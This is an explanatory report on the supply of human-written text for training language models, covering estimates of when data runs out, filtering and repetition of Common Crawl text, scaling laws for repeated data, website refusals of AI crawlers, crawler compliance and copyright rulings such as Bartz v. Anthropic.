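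(Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure is probably an inference from computing power and not a disclosed size.)

The pause may have causes other than a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that in 2025 companies didn't have enough chips for much larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on its main dataset, and that they could improve their models more cheaply by training them to reason. OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for the previous model. When demand grows more slowly, the exhaustion date moves later even if the stock stays the same, as happened with the copper forecast in *The Limits to Growth*.

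Spending on training has since increased. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI needed nearly an octillion calculations, or 10²⁷, to train GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its own records, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Neither figure comes with a dataset size, but the formula for D shows how much text each run could have used if all the computing power had gone into reading it:

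| Overtraining | Grok 4 (trillion tokens) | GPT-6 Astra (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 58 |
| 5 times | 91 | 129 |
| 10 times | 129 | 183 |
| 100 times | 408 | 577 |

Either run would have needed the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens only with extreme overtraining. The estimates are also likely to be too high, because companies now use much of their computing power for reasoning, which needs little human text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained an earlier reasoning model, R1, with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own.

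The exhaustion date depends heavily on the size of the leading companies' datasets, which they have not disclosed. If the largest dataset at the end of 2026 is still 36 trillion tokens and growth resumes at 2.4 times a year, datasets will equal the effective stock in the spring of 2029. If some company is already using 150 trillion, that will happen in the autumn of 2027. The forecast of 2028 falls between these dates, so it has held up reasonably well so far, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

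Epoch AI's later work has not changed the estimate much. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, kept the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and found that datasets were growing 2.7 times a year. It concluded that developers could be using all public human text before 2030, especially if they overtrained. The table of datasets gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language models, which would exhaust the text even sooner. There appears to be no newer estimate of the stock, and none of the ten short analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to early December 2026 deals with it.

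*AI in 2030* did not expect data as a whole to run out by 2030, because developers could also use images, video and AI-written text. It suggested that images, video and audio might make the public stock at least ten times as large. The 2024 paper estimated a smaller increase. It put images and video at 1,650 trillion tokens and raw text at 510 trillion, so adding them would make the stock about four times as large. That would delay exhaustion by only 1.6 years, even if a token of video taught a language model as much as a token of text.

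### Claims that the data has already run out

Some AI leaders think the limit has already arrived. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that AI had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him calling data "the fossil fuel of AI" and adding, "we have but one internet." A month later, Elon Musk also said that AI companies had exhausted the available training data, according to an article by the software company SAP.

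Disclosed datasets do not support the simplest form of Sutskever's claim. When he spoke, the largest dataset in Epoch AI's table had 18 trillion tokens, and within five months Alibaba disclosed one twice that size. However, some of the added text may have been generated by other AI models, which would not count against his point about human writing.

Sutskever may have been closer to the truth about text that is easy to collect. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is good enough to use, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens before any repetition. Disclosed datasets of 33 to 36 trillion tokens are already in that range. A developer that relied on the archive could therefore run short of new text long before anyone had used the whole indexed web. But the 130 trillion figure is rough too, since Epoch AI elsewhere describes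 Common Crawl as holding hundreds of trillions of words, which would at least double it.

A total for the whole web can also hide shortages in particular languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to the effective stock, there are about 4 trillion tokens of usable Chinese text, about an eighth of what DeepSeek used for its latest model. Chinese developers therefore have to rely largely on text in other languages or from other sources. Stan also reports that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets.

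AI has continued to improve even where datasets have stopped growing. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on slightly less text than Alibaba had used for Qwen3 a year earlier, and judged that the new model's reasoning was only three to six months behind that of the best models. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

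Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue for a while past the exhaustion date, because developers can still train larger models on the same text. They calculated that with 300 trillion tokens this could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before improvement leveled off. Developers would then need new kinds of data or ways of learning more from the text they had, and the researchers expected them to succeed.

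Patel and Han tested how much improvements in training text had already contributed to progress in pretraining. They trained small models on combinations of datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They cautioned that the choice of text may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer material. They also left open whether AI-written text can replace new human writing, and warned that if it cannot, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall.

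## Filtering and repeating web text

Epoch AI's estimate of usable text depends on how much of the web is good enough to use and how many times a model can usefully train on it. Researchers have tested both with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In 2024 one team filtered 240 trillion tokens from the archive down to 3.8 trillion. Other teams have since kept more text from largely the same pages, or found ways for a model to learn more from each token.

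### From web pages to training text

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used every page that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, about 200 billion documents. They produced a training set called DCLM-Baseline in four steps:

1. They extracted the text from each page's code, leaving out menus, headers and advertisements.
2. They applied simple rules to drop pages that were not in English, looked like spam or repeated themselves too much.
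3. They removed copies and near-copies.
4. They scored the remaining pages with a small classifier and kept roughly the best tenth. They had trained the classifier to prefer pages that resembled sample instructions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

The amount of text fell as follows, in trillions of tokens:

| Stage | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 240 | 24 |
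| Removing copies and scoring quality | 24 | 3.8 |
| Removing the near-copies that were left | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The 24 trillion figure comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). The last row is an estimate by Su, Kong and colleagues in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) and was not part of the original pipeline. Li and colleagues had looked for near-copies only within separate portions of the archive, so copies in different portions remained. Only about 0.4% of the original tokens were both high-scoring and unique.

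Removing text that isn't in English accounts for much of the early loss. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied some of the simple rules one at a time to a sample of the same archive. The English rule kept 28% of the tokens, a rule against repetitive pages kept 45%, and all the rules together kept 13%.

Duplicates account for much of the rest, because Common Crawl visits the same pages again and again. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents at each step, in billions:

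| Step | Documents in | Documents out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 252.6 | 38.8 |
| Removing exact copies | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| Removing near-copies | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.8 | 9.7 |

To find near-copies, the developers reduced each document to a short fingerprint that similar documents are likely to share, then compared only the documents whose fingerprints matched. Finally, they cut repeated passages, which removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents. They ended with about 8 trillion tokens. A newer pipeline lost a similar share to duplicates. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

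The first step, extraction, also affects how much text is left at the end. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two extraction programs on 13 of Common Crawl's collections. One left 80 billion high-quality tokens and the other 104 billion. When they also stopped applying the simple rules, the total rose to 127 billion, so the rules had been discarding good text along with the bad. *AICC* (2025) used a model trained to do the extraction and kept 372 billion tokens after filtering, compared with 317 billion from an older program followed by the same filters.

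### Yields since 2023

Many developers used to think that web text was worse for training than collections such as books and papers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) challenged that view with 5 trillion tokens of English filtered from Common Crawl, of which its developers released 600 billion. Later teams borrowed its rules and added more filters. The table gives the size of each dataset in trillions of tokens:

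| Dataset | Year | Published size | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 5.0 | – |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 web pool | 2025 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

(Su and colleagues estimated the unique tokens for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and counted them for Nemotron-CC. The Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates by their own criteria, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable.)

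FineWeb is the largest of these partly because its developers removed duplicates only within each of the 96 Common Crawl collections they used, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains. A page saved in several collections can therefore appear several times. Keeping these duplicates may be reasonable, because the Olmo 3 developers cite evidence that pages with many copies tend to be better than average, so removing the extra copies also removes a sign of quality. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

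Su and colleagues got about four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline from a slightly larger archive. They found that the two best-known classifiers each identified only about 10% of the high-quality tokens. They therefore scored every page with three classifiers and kept the highest score, so a page that only one classifier rated highly could still count as high-quality.

These yields allow a rough check on Epoch AI's figures, which imply that Common Crawl holds 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens in all languages. Nemotron-CC contains 4.4 trillion unique tokens of English, and the Olmo 3 pool contains 8.1 trillion. If English makes up 28% of the archive, as in Mohri and colleagues' sample, and other languages have as much good text per page, the total for all languages would be 16 to 29 trillion, which is in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

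### Quality scores as a cut-off grade

A classifier's threshold works much like a mine's cut-off grade. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. The lower threshold quadruples the stock but reduces its average quality.

Mining companies plot how much ore they would have at each cut-off grade. Su and colleagues' quality tiers give a similar curve for the English part of Common Crawl:

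| Lowest tier kept | Tokens kept (billions) | Share of unique text |
|---|---|---|
| High | 553 | 13% |
| Medium-high | 1,057 | 24% |
| Medium | 3,080 | 70% |
| Medium-low | 3,974 | 91% |
| Low | 4,376 | 100% |

To set the tiers, they grouped the text by classifier score, gave a partly trained model extra training on each group and compared its performance on nine tasks.

They also trained models with 8 billion parameters on different datasets for 1 trillion tokens each. The model trained on their whole dataset scored 53.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25. The model trained on a small subset, which combined the best pages with questions and answers generated from them, scored 59.0. But models trained on the two versions of FineWeb-Edu had the same average over ten tests, even though one version had a stricter threshold. The stricter version has only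 0.2 trillion unique tokens, so the model must have been trained on each of them at least three or four times on average. That repetition may have canceled the benefit of better text.

More computing power lowers the quality at which text is worth using, just as cheaper processing lowers the cut-off grade in mining. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with no filter and with five different filters. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter once they had trained for long enough.

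The larger models could even use text that looks like rubbish. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters performed better than one trained on the original text alone. Shuffling a sentence about Paris and France destroys its grammar, but the two names still appear together, which is informative. False statements could do more harm, since a model might learn them, but in a small check, documents that supported the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

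Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole 240-trillion-token archive, not filtering would become better than filtering at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 1,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If training runs keep growing fivefold each year, they will reach that size in a little over four years. The estimate is speculative, because the largest pool tested had 10 billion tokens and the projection covers only the RefinedWeb filtering rules. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to help at present compute budgets.

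### Rewriting pages with a model

A mine can also process poor ore to make it richer. Similarly, Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite 403 billion tokens of low-quality text in the style of Wikipedia, which removed errors and repetition and left 336 billion tokens.

They also rewrote good pages to get more versions of the same information. The model produced about 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion high-quality ones, as summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. NVIDIA later extended this to the next quality tier down, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from it.

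*Recycling the Web* (2025) gives a direct measure of the benefit. Its developers kept the best 10% of a pool of web text, and compared training on that alone with training on the same text plus an equal amount of rewritten text. They also tried twice as much original high-quality text:

| Model and training text | Passes | MMLU | Average of 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 14 billion tokens of web text | 10 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
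| The same, plus 14 billion rewritten tokens | 5 | 29.2 | 36.9 |
| 28 billion tokens of equally good web text | 5 | 26.8 | 35.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, 34.5 billion tokens of web text | 8 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| The same, plus 34.5 billion rewritten tokens | 4 | 49.9 | 47.9 |

The smaller model improved more with rewritten text than with the same amount of additional web text. Its MMLU scores are weak evidence for this because they are close to chance, but its average over 22 tasks was also higher with rewritten text. The larger model gained seven points on MMLU.

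Rewriting has limits. Su and colleagues chose prompts that make the model rephrase a page without adding knowledge, so the facts still have to come from people's writing. The model oversimplified long passages and lost detail, so they had to divide pages into short pieces. Classifiers can also misjudge the results. NVIDIA translated pages from nine languages into English and discovered after training had begun that classifiers had given high quality scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations.

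### How much repeated text is worth

Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the benefit by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 1,500 passes over the data. They fitted this law:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the U tokens repeated R times. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value, which they estimated at about 15. At 15, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

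For four passes, R is 3:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] = 3.72U

Four passes over 1 trillion tokens are therefore worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, or 93% of what 4 trillion fresh tokens would be worth. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + 15), or 16U. No number of passes can make a text worth more than 16 times its size:

| Passes | Worth of all passes (multiples of U) | Worth of the last pass |
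|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 0 |

The largest models in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" did almost as well with four passes over the same text as with one pass over new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss (its error in predicting new text) only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens once.

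The lower rows of the table are less reliable. A model trained on the same text too many times begins to overfit, memorizing the text and getting worse at predicting anything new. The law doesn't account for this, because D′ never falls as the number of passes grows. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the law was much too optimistic for some runs, including one with 44 passes.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the missing penalty. In the simplest version of their law, the loss of a model with N parameters is

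loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited text and model size. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, the third is the extra loss from too little training, and the last is the extra loss from overfitting. The overfitting term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. The constants A, B, P, α and β come from experiments.

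This changes how developers should spend a fixed amount of computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended making more passes with a smaller model. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and the same computing power. The last column shows perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better:

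| Law | Parameters (billions) | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as fresh text | 0.70 | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 | 3 | 17.7 |

### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and makes memorizing harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

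Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, investigated how far such methods could go if computing power were free and text scarce. They gave every model the same 200 million tokens. With ordinary training, the loss eventually rose if they made too many passes or used too large a model. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models kept improving. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling, which helped further:

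| Method | Lowest loss | Data advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, models of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

A data advantage of 5.17 means ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text, or about 1 billion tokens, to reach the same loss. The figures in the last two rows are extrapolated from smaller models, because nobody can train unlimited ones. Among models that Kim and colleagues trained, the advantage was 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for five such models combined.

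Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but developers can train a single small model to imitate the group. Kim and colleagues compressed eight models into one model the same size as each of the originals and kept 83% of the gain from combining them.

A June 2026 paper corrected a claim about diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had argued that these models learn more from scarce text than ordinary models do. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculated that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same 1 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse.

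Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the advantage of diffusion models on 100 million tokens using standard weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the original difference had come from poor settings for the ordinary model. They also showed that hiding some of the words could help ordinary models, and estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

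In October 2026, Baron, Berman and colleagues found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that, beyond a fairly small computing budget, a developer who followed Lovelace and colleagues' recommendations would get a worse model by using more computing power. Lovelace and colleagues had kept weight decay fixed for all model sizes and had not considered training several models. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay to the amount of text, model size and number of passes, and used any extra computing power to train more models. On 100 million tokens, they reduced the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 with the same computing power, and to below 3.20 with ten times as much.

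### Would this work with trillions of tokens?

The largest disclosed text datasets have about 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used in their main tests. Better filtering and rewriting have already worked at close to that scale. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from their dataset. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was also trained on 15 trillion tokens.

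The evidence on repetition comes from smaller training runs. Muennighoff and colleagues' longest runs covered 900 billion tokens, including repeats. A few passes are probably safe for much larger datasets too, because leading models are now small relative to their training text. Lovelace and colleagues' best model in the table above had more than four parameters for every unique token, whereas Mohri and colleagues take 600 tokens per parameter as typical of a leading model today. If such a model were trained four times on a quarter as much text, it would still have 150 unique tokens per parameter, and the overfitting penalty for each repeat would be hundreds of times smaller than for Lovelace and colleagues' model.

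The same reasoning suggests that Kim and colleagues' methods would help leading models less than the small ones they tested. Strong weight decay works mainly by preventing overfitting, and a model trained on so much text per parameter overfits little anyway.

Kim and colleagues expect the fivefold advantage to persist. They repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each method's results. All the curves fell at nearly the same rate toward nearly the same minimum loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the rates and minimums are equal, the advantage stays the same for any amount of text.

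But small differences between the curves matter over such a long extrapolation. At 200 million tokens, the loss from ordinary training is about 1.8 above the minimum. At 36 trillion, the extrapolated loss is only about 0.11 above it, and the estimates of the minimum differ by 0.07. If the new method had the higher minimum, ordinary training would overtake it before 36 trillion tokens, but if it had the lower one, its advantage would be far more than fivefold.

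Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. Repeating the experiment with five combined models on 36 trillion tokens, in the same proportions, would require about 250 trillion parameters per model. If each model made 16 passes over the data, training would take about 4 × 10³⁰ operations, or 4,000 times the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra.

Developers could use these methods sooner where text is scarcer. Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters extra training in mathematics. Eight versions of it, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens and then combined, did slightly better on average than one trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens.

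### Why the gains do not multiply

It is tempting to take the improvement from a strict filter and multiply it by the gain from repetition. But a stricter filter leaves less text, so a training run of a given length has to repeat it more often, and each repeat is worth less. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues' law gives these values, with text in trillions of tokens:

| Dataset | Unique tokens | Passes needed | Worth in fresh tokens |
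|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold of 3 | 0.2 | 75 | 3.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 | 15 | 10.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold of 2 | 1.1 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Nemotron-CC without rewritten text | 4.4 | 3.4 | 14.2 |

The strictest filter wastes almost 80% of the training run. The actual result would probably be worse, because models can overfit well before 75 passes. A run of 1 trillion tokens would need only five passes over the same dataset and would lose little.

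The law counts how much text there is and ignores how good it is, so a strict filter can still win when the number of passes is moderate. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this with German, which has far less web text than English. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One read a random selection of web pages once. The others read smaller, filtered sets until they had read the same total:

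| Training text | Unique tokens (billions) | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 100 | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 28 | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's filtered set | 21 | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strictest of their own filters gave the best result, and its advantage lasted for at least seven passes in further tests. The other team's set was even smaller but did worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weak models that chose its pages. Repetition helped only when the filter had picked good text.

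The gains from adding code and repeating data do combine. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of a model's training text with computer code did not lower its scores on language tasks. They suggested doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on it four times, which would give eight times as many useful tokens. The gains combine because code adds new tokens, whereas a stricter filter removes them.

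The best combination of filtering and repetition also depends on the cost of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a law that can include that cost. Under this law, smaller datasets and more passes become better choices as text gets more expensive.

The Olmo 3 developers treated filtering and repetition as a single choice. They used only a third of the web documents in their pool and repeated mostly the better ones. They also used each token in their code collection about three times on average, and each token from web pages about mathematics over four times.

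## Gaining and losing access to text

A developer can get more out of the text it holds with better filters and more training passes. But website owners, publishers and courts can grant or refuse it access to text, much as governments grant or refuse drilling permits.

### How websites refuse crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. These two lines ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay away from a whole site:

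```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The robots.txt format dates from the mid-1990s and suits AI poorly. An owner who wants to keep out every AI company has to know the names of all their crawlers. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, the owner may have to accept both or refuse both. The file is also only a request, which a crawler can ignore.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training data, studied how many owners had begun to refuse AI companies. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 websites behind three public training sets drawn from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 largest sites in each set, about 3,950 in all after overlaps, and 10,000 more at random from the 10.1 million sites common to all three. They then compared archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files from January 2016 to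 April 2024. The table gives the share of tokens on sites that completely barred at least one AI company or web archive:

| Text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three training sets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

These shares overstate what any one company lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one organization. The largest sites in one of the training sets barred OpenAI from 25.9% of their tokens, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%.

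Terms of service are much stricter. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms restricted how others could use the text. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but the terms might give an owner grounds to sue.

All the text in the audit was already in training sets, and changing a robots.txt file does not delete old copies. Developers first lose access to new and updated pages. Those who start collecting later lose more, unless they can get the older pages from an archive.

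### Blocking since 2024

Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Later studies have mostly counted sites instead of tokens, so they cannot test the forecast directly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries, most of them small. Refusal is far more common among popular sites:

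| Sites | Date | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Top thousand worldwide | August–September 2025 | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 | August–September 2025 | 13.4% |
| Top million | August–September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.8% |
| German sites | October 2026 | 0.7% |

(The first three rows count sites that bar GPTBot, and the last two count any refusal of AI training.)

The European figures are probably too low because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from Slovakia's official register, 4.3% of sites refused, compared with 2.9% of those on the Common Crawl list.

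Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled educational web text that Common Crawl had collected before 2024, and found that over 20% of the tokens came from sites that now bar Common Crawl's crawler. The sample covered only sites in the top million, so the closest comparison is the 20–33% that Longpre and colleagues found for the largest sites.

Among news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting, 55% bar GPTBot, compared with under 4% of those with a low rating. These refusals have not yet lowered the general quality of web text by the measure that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used, which is the share of tokens that a classifier rated as educational. That share was 8.3% before 2022 and has been 9.7% since.

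### Who makes the decision

For many sites, the company that runs the software decides whether to refuse AI training. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops, seems to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. Owners can change the setting, but Lawenda found the line on about 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops. Without those shops, the Czech share in the table would be 0.8% instead of 3.8%. At most 2.1% of owners refuse AI training when they have to switch the refusal on themselves.

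The choice of default matters most at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Since July 2025, it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes blocking as the default. Cloudflare can enforce a block by turning crawlers away before they reach the site. These blocks do not appear in robots.txt files, so surveys of those files miss them.

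Cloudflare justified the change by saying that search engines had traditionally sent visitors to the sites they copied, while AI companies did not. According to its mid-2025 data, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor that Google sent back. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare has a commercial interest, since it runs a marketplace where sites can charge crawlers for access.

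By September 2025, 3.8 million domains were refusing AI training through a robots.txt file that Cloudflare writes for them, according to Cloudflare (2025). Lee and Becker (2026) announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would tighten its defaults for new domains from September 15, 2026, blocking training crawlers on pages with advertisements. Customers who blocked training would also block crawlers that combined it with search, including Google's.

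That could have removed sites from search results. On the day the defaults took effect, Cloudflare introduced a setting, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that lets sites refuse training and stay in search (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honor these refusals, while Microsoft's Bing support for refusals made through robots.txt was still pending. Refusing AI training therefore puts a site's search placement at less risk, which may lead more owners to do it.

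### Do crawlers obey?

Obedience varies greatly between companies. In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested crawlers on a busy university website. They posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The strictest version barred most crawlers from every page, so an obedient crawler would request only the robots.txt file itself:

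| Crawler | Company | Company promises to obey | Requests that obeyed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

When another version of the file left one part of the site open, only 31% of GPTBot's requests kept to that part. Some of the violations may have come from impostors, since any program can call itself GPTBot. Fetching a page does not prove that a company trained on it. Apple, for example, also uses its crawler for search.

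*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarizes an earlier study that also found that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. But Longpre and colleagues mention accusations that several AI developers had bypassed robots.txt to copy publishers' websites. They thought the companies might be treating pages fetched to answer users' questions differently from pages collected for training, but could not confirm this. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

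Developers can also get a page without visiting the site. Among sites that barred AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also barred Common Crawl, which archives web pages. A developer whose own crawler is barred can therefore often find the same page in that archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a site admits the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, the site's text can appear in their conversations, and a company that trains on conversations could then learn from it.

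### What courts have allowed

In the European Union, companies may copy text for AI training unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. Providers of general-purpose models must identify and respect these reservations. Courts have not settled whether a default like Shoptet's counts as the owner's decision.

American companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The most important ruling for books came in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies.

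The judge ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, and that scanning the bought copies was too, since Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But the judge considered the pirated copies separately, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, and ruled that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The payment covered past copying and did not give Anthropic a license for future training.

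The two routes differ greatly in cost. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens is 8 million books. At $3,000 each, the books would cost $24 billion. If a company could buy and scan used copies for $20 each, they would cost $160 million. The ruling is therefore like a permit that lets a mining company extract the same ore more cheaply.

Two days after the Bartz ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, on the narrower ground that the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's training harmed the market for their books. The judge thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

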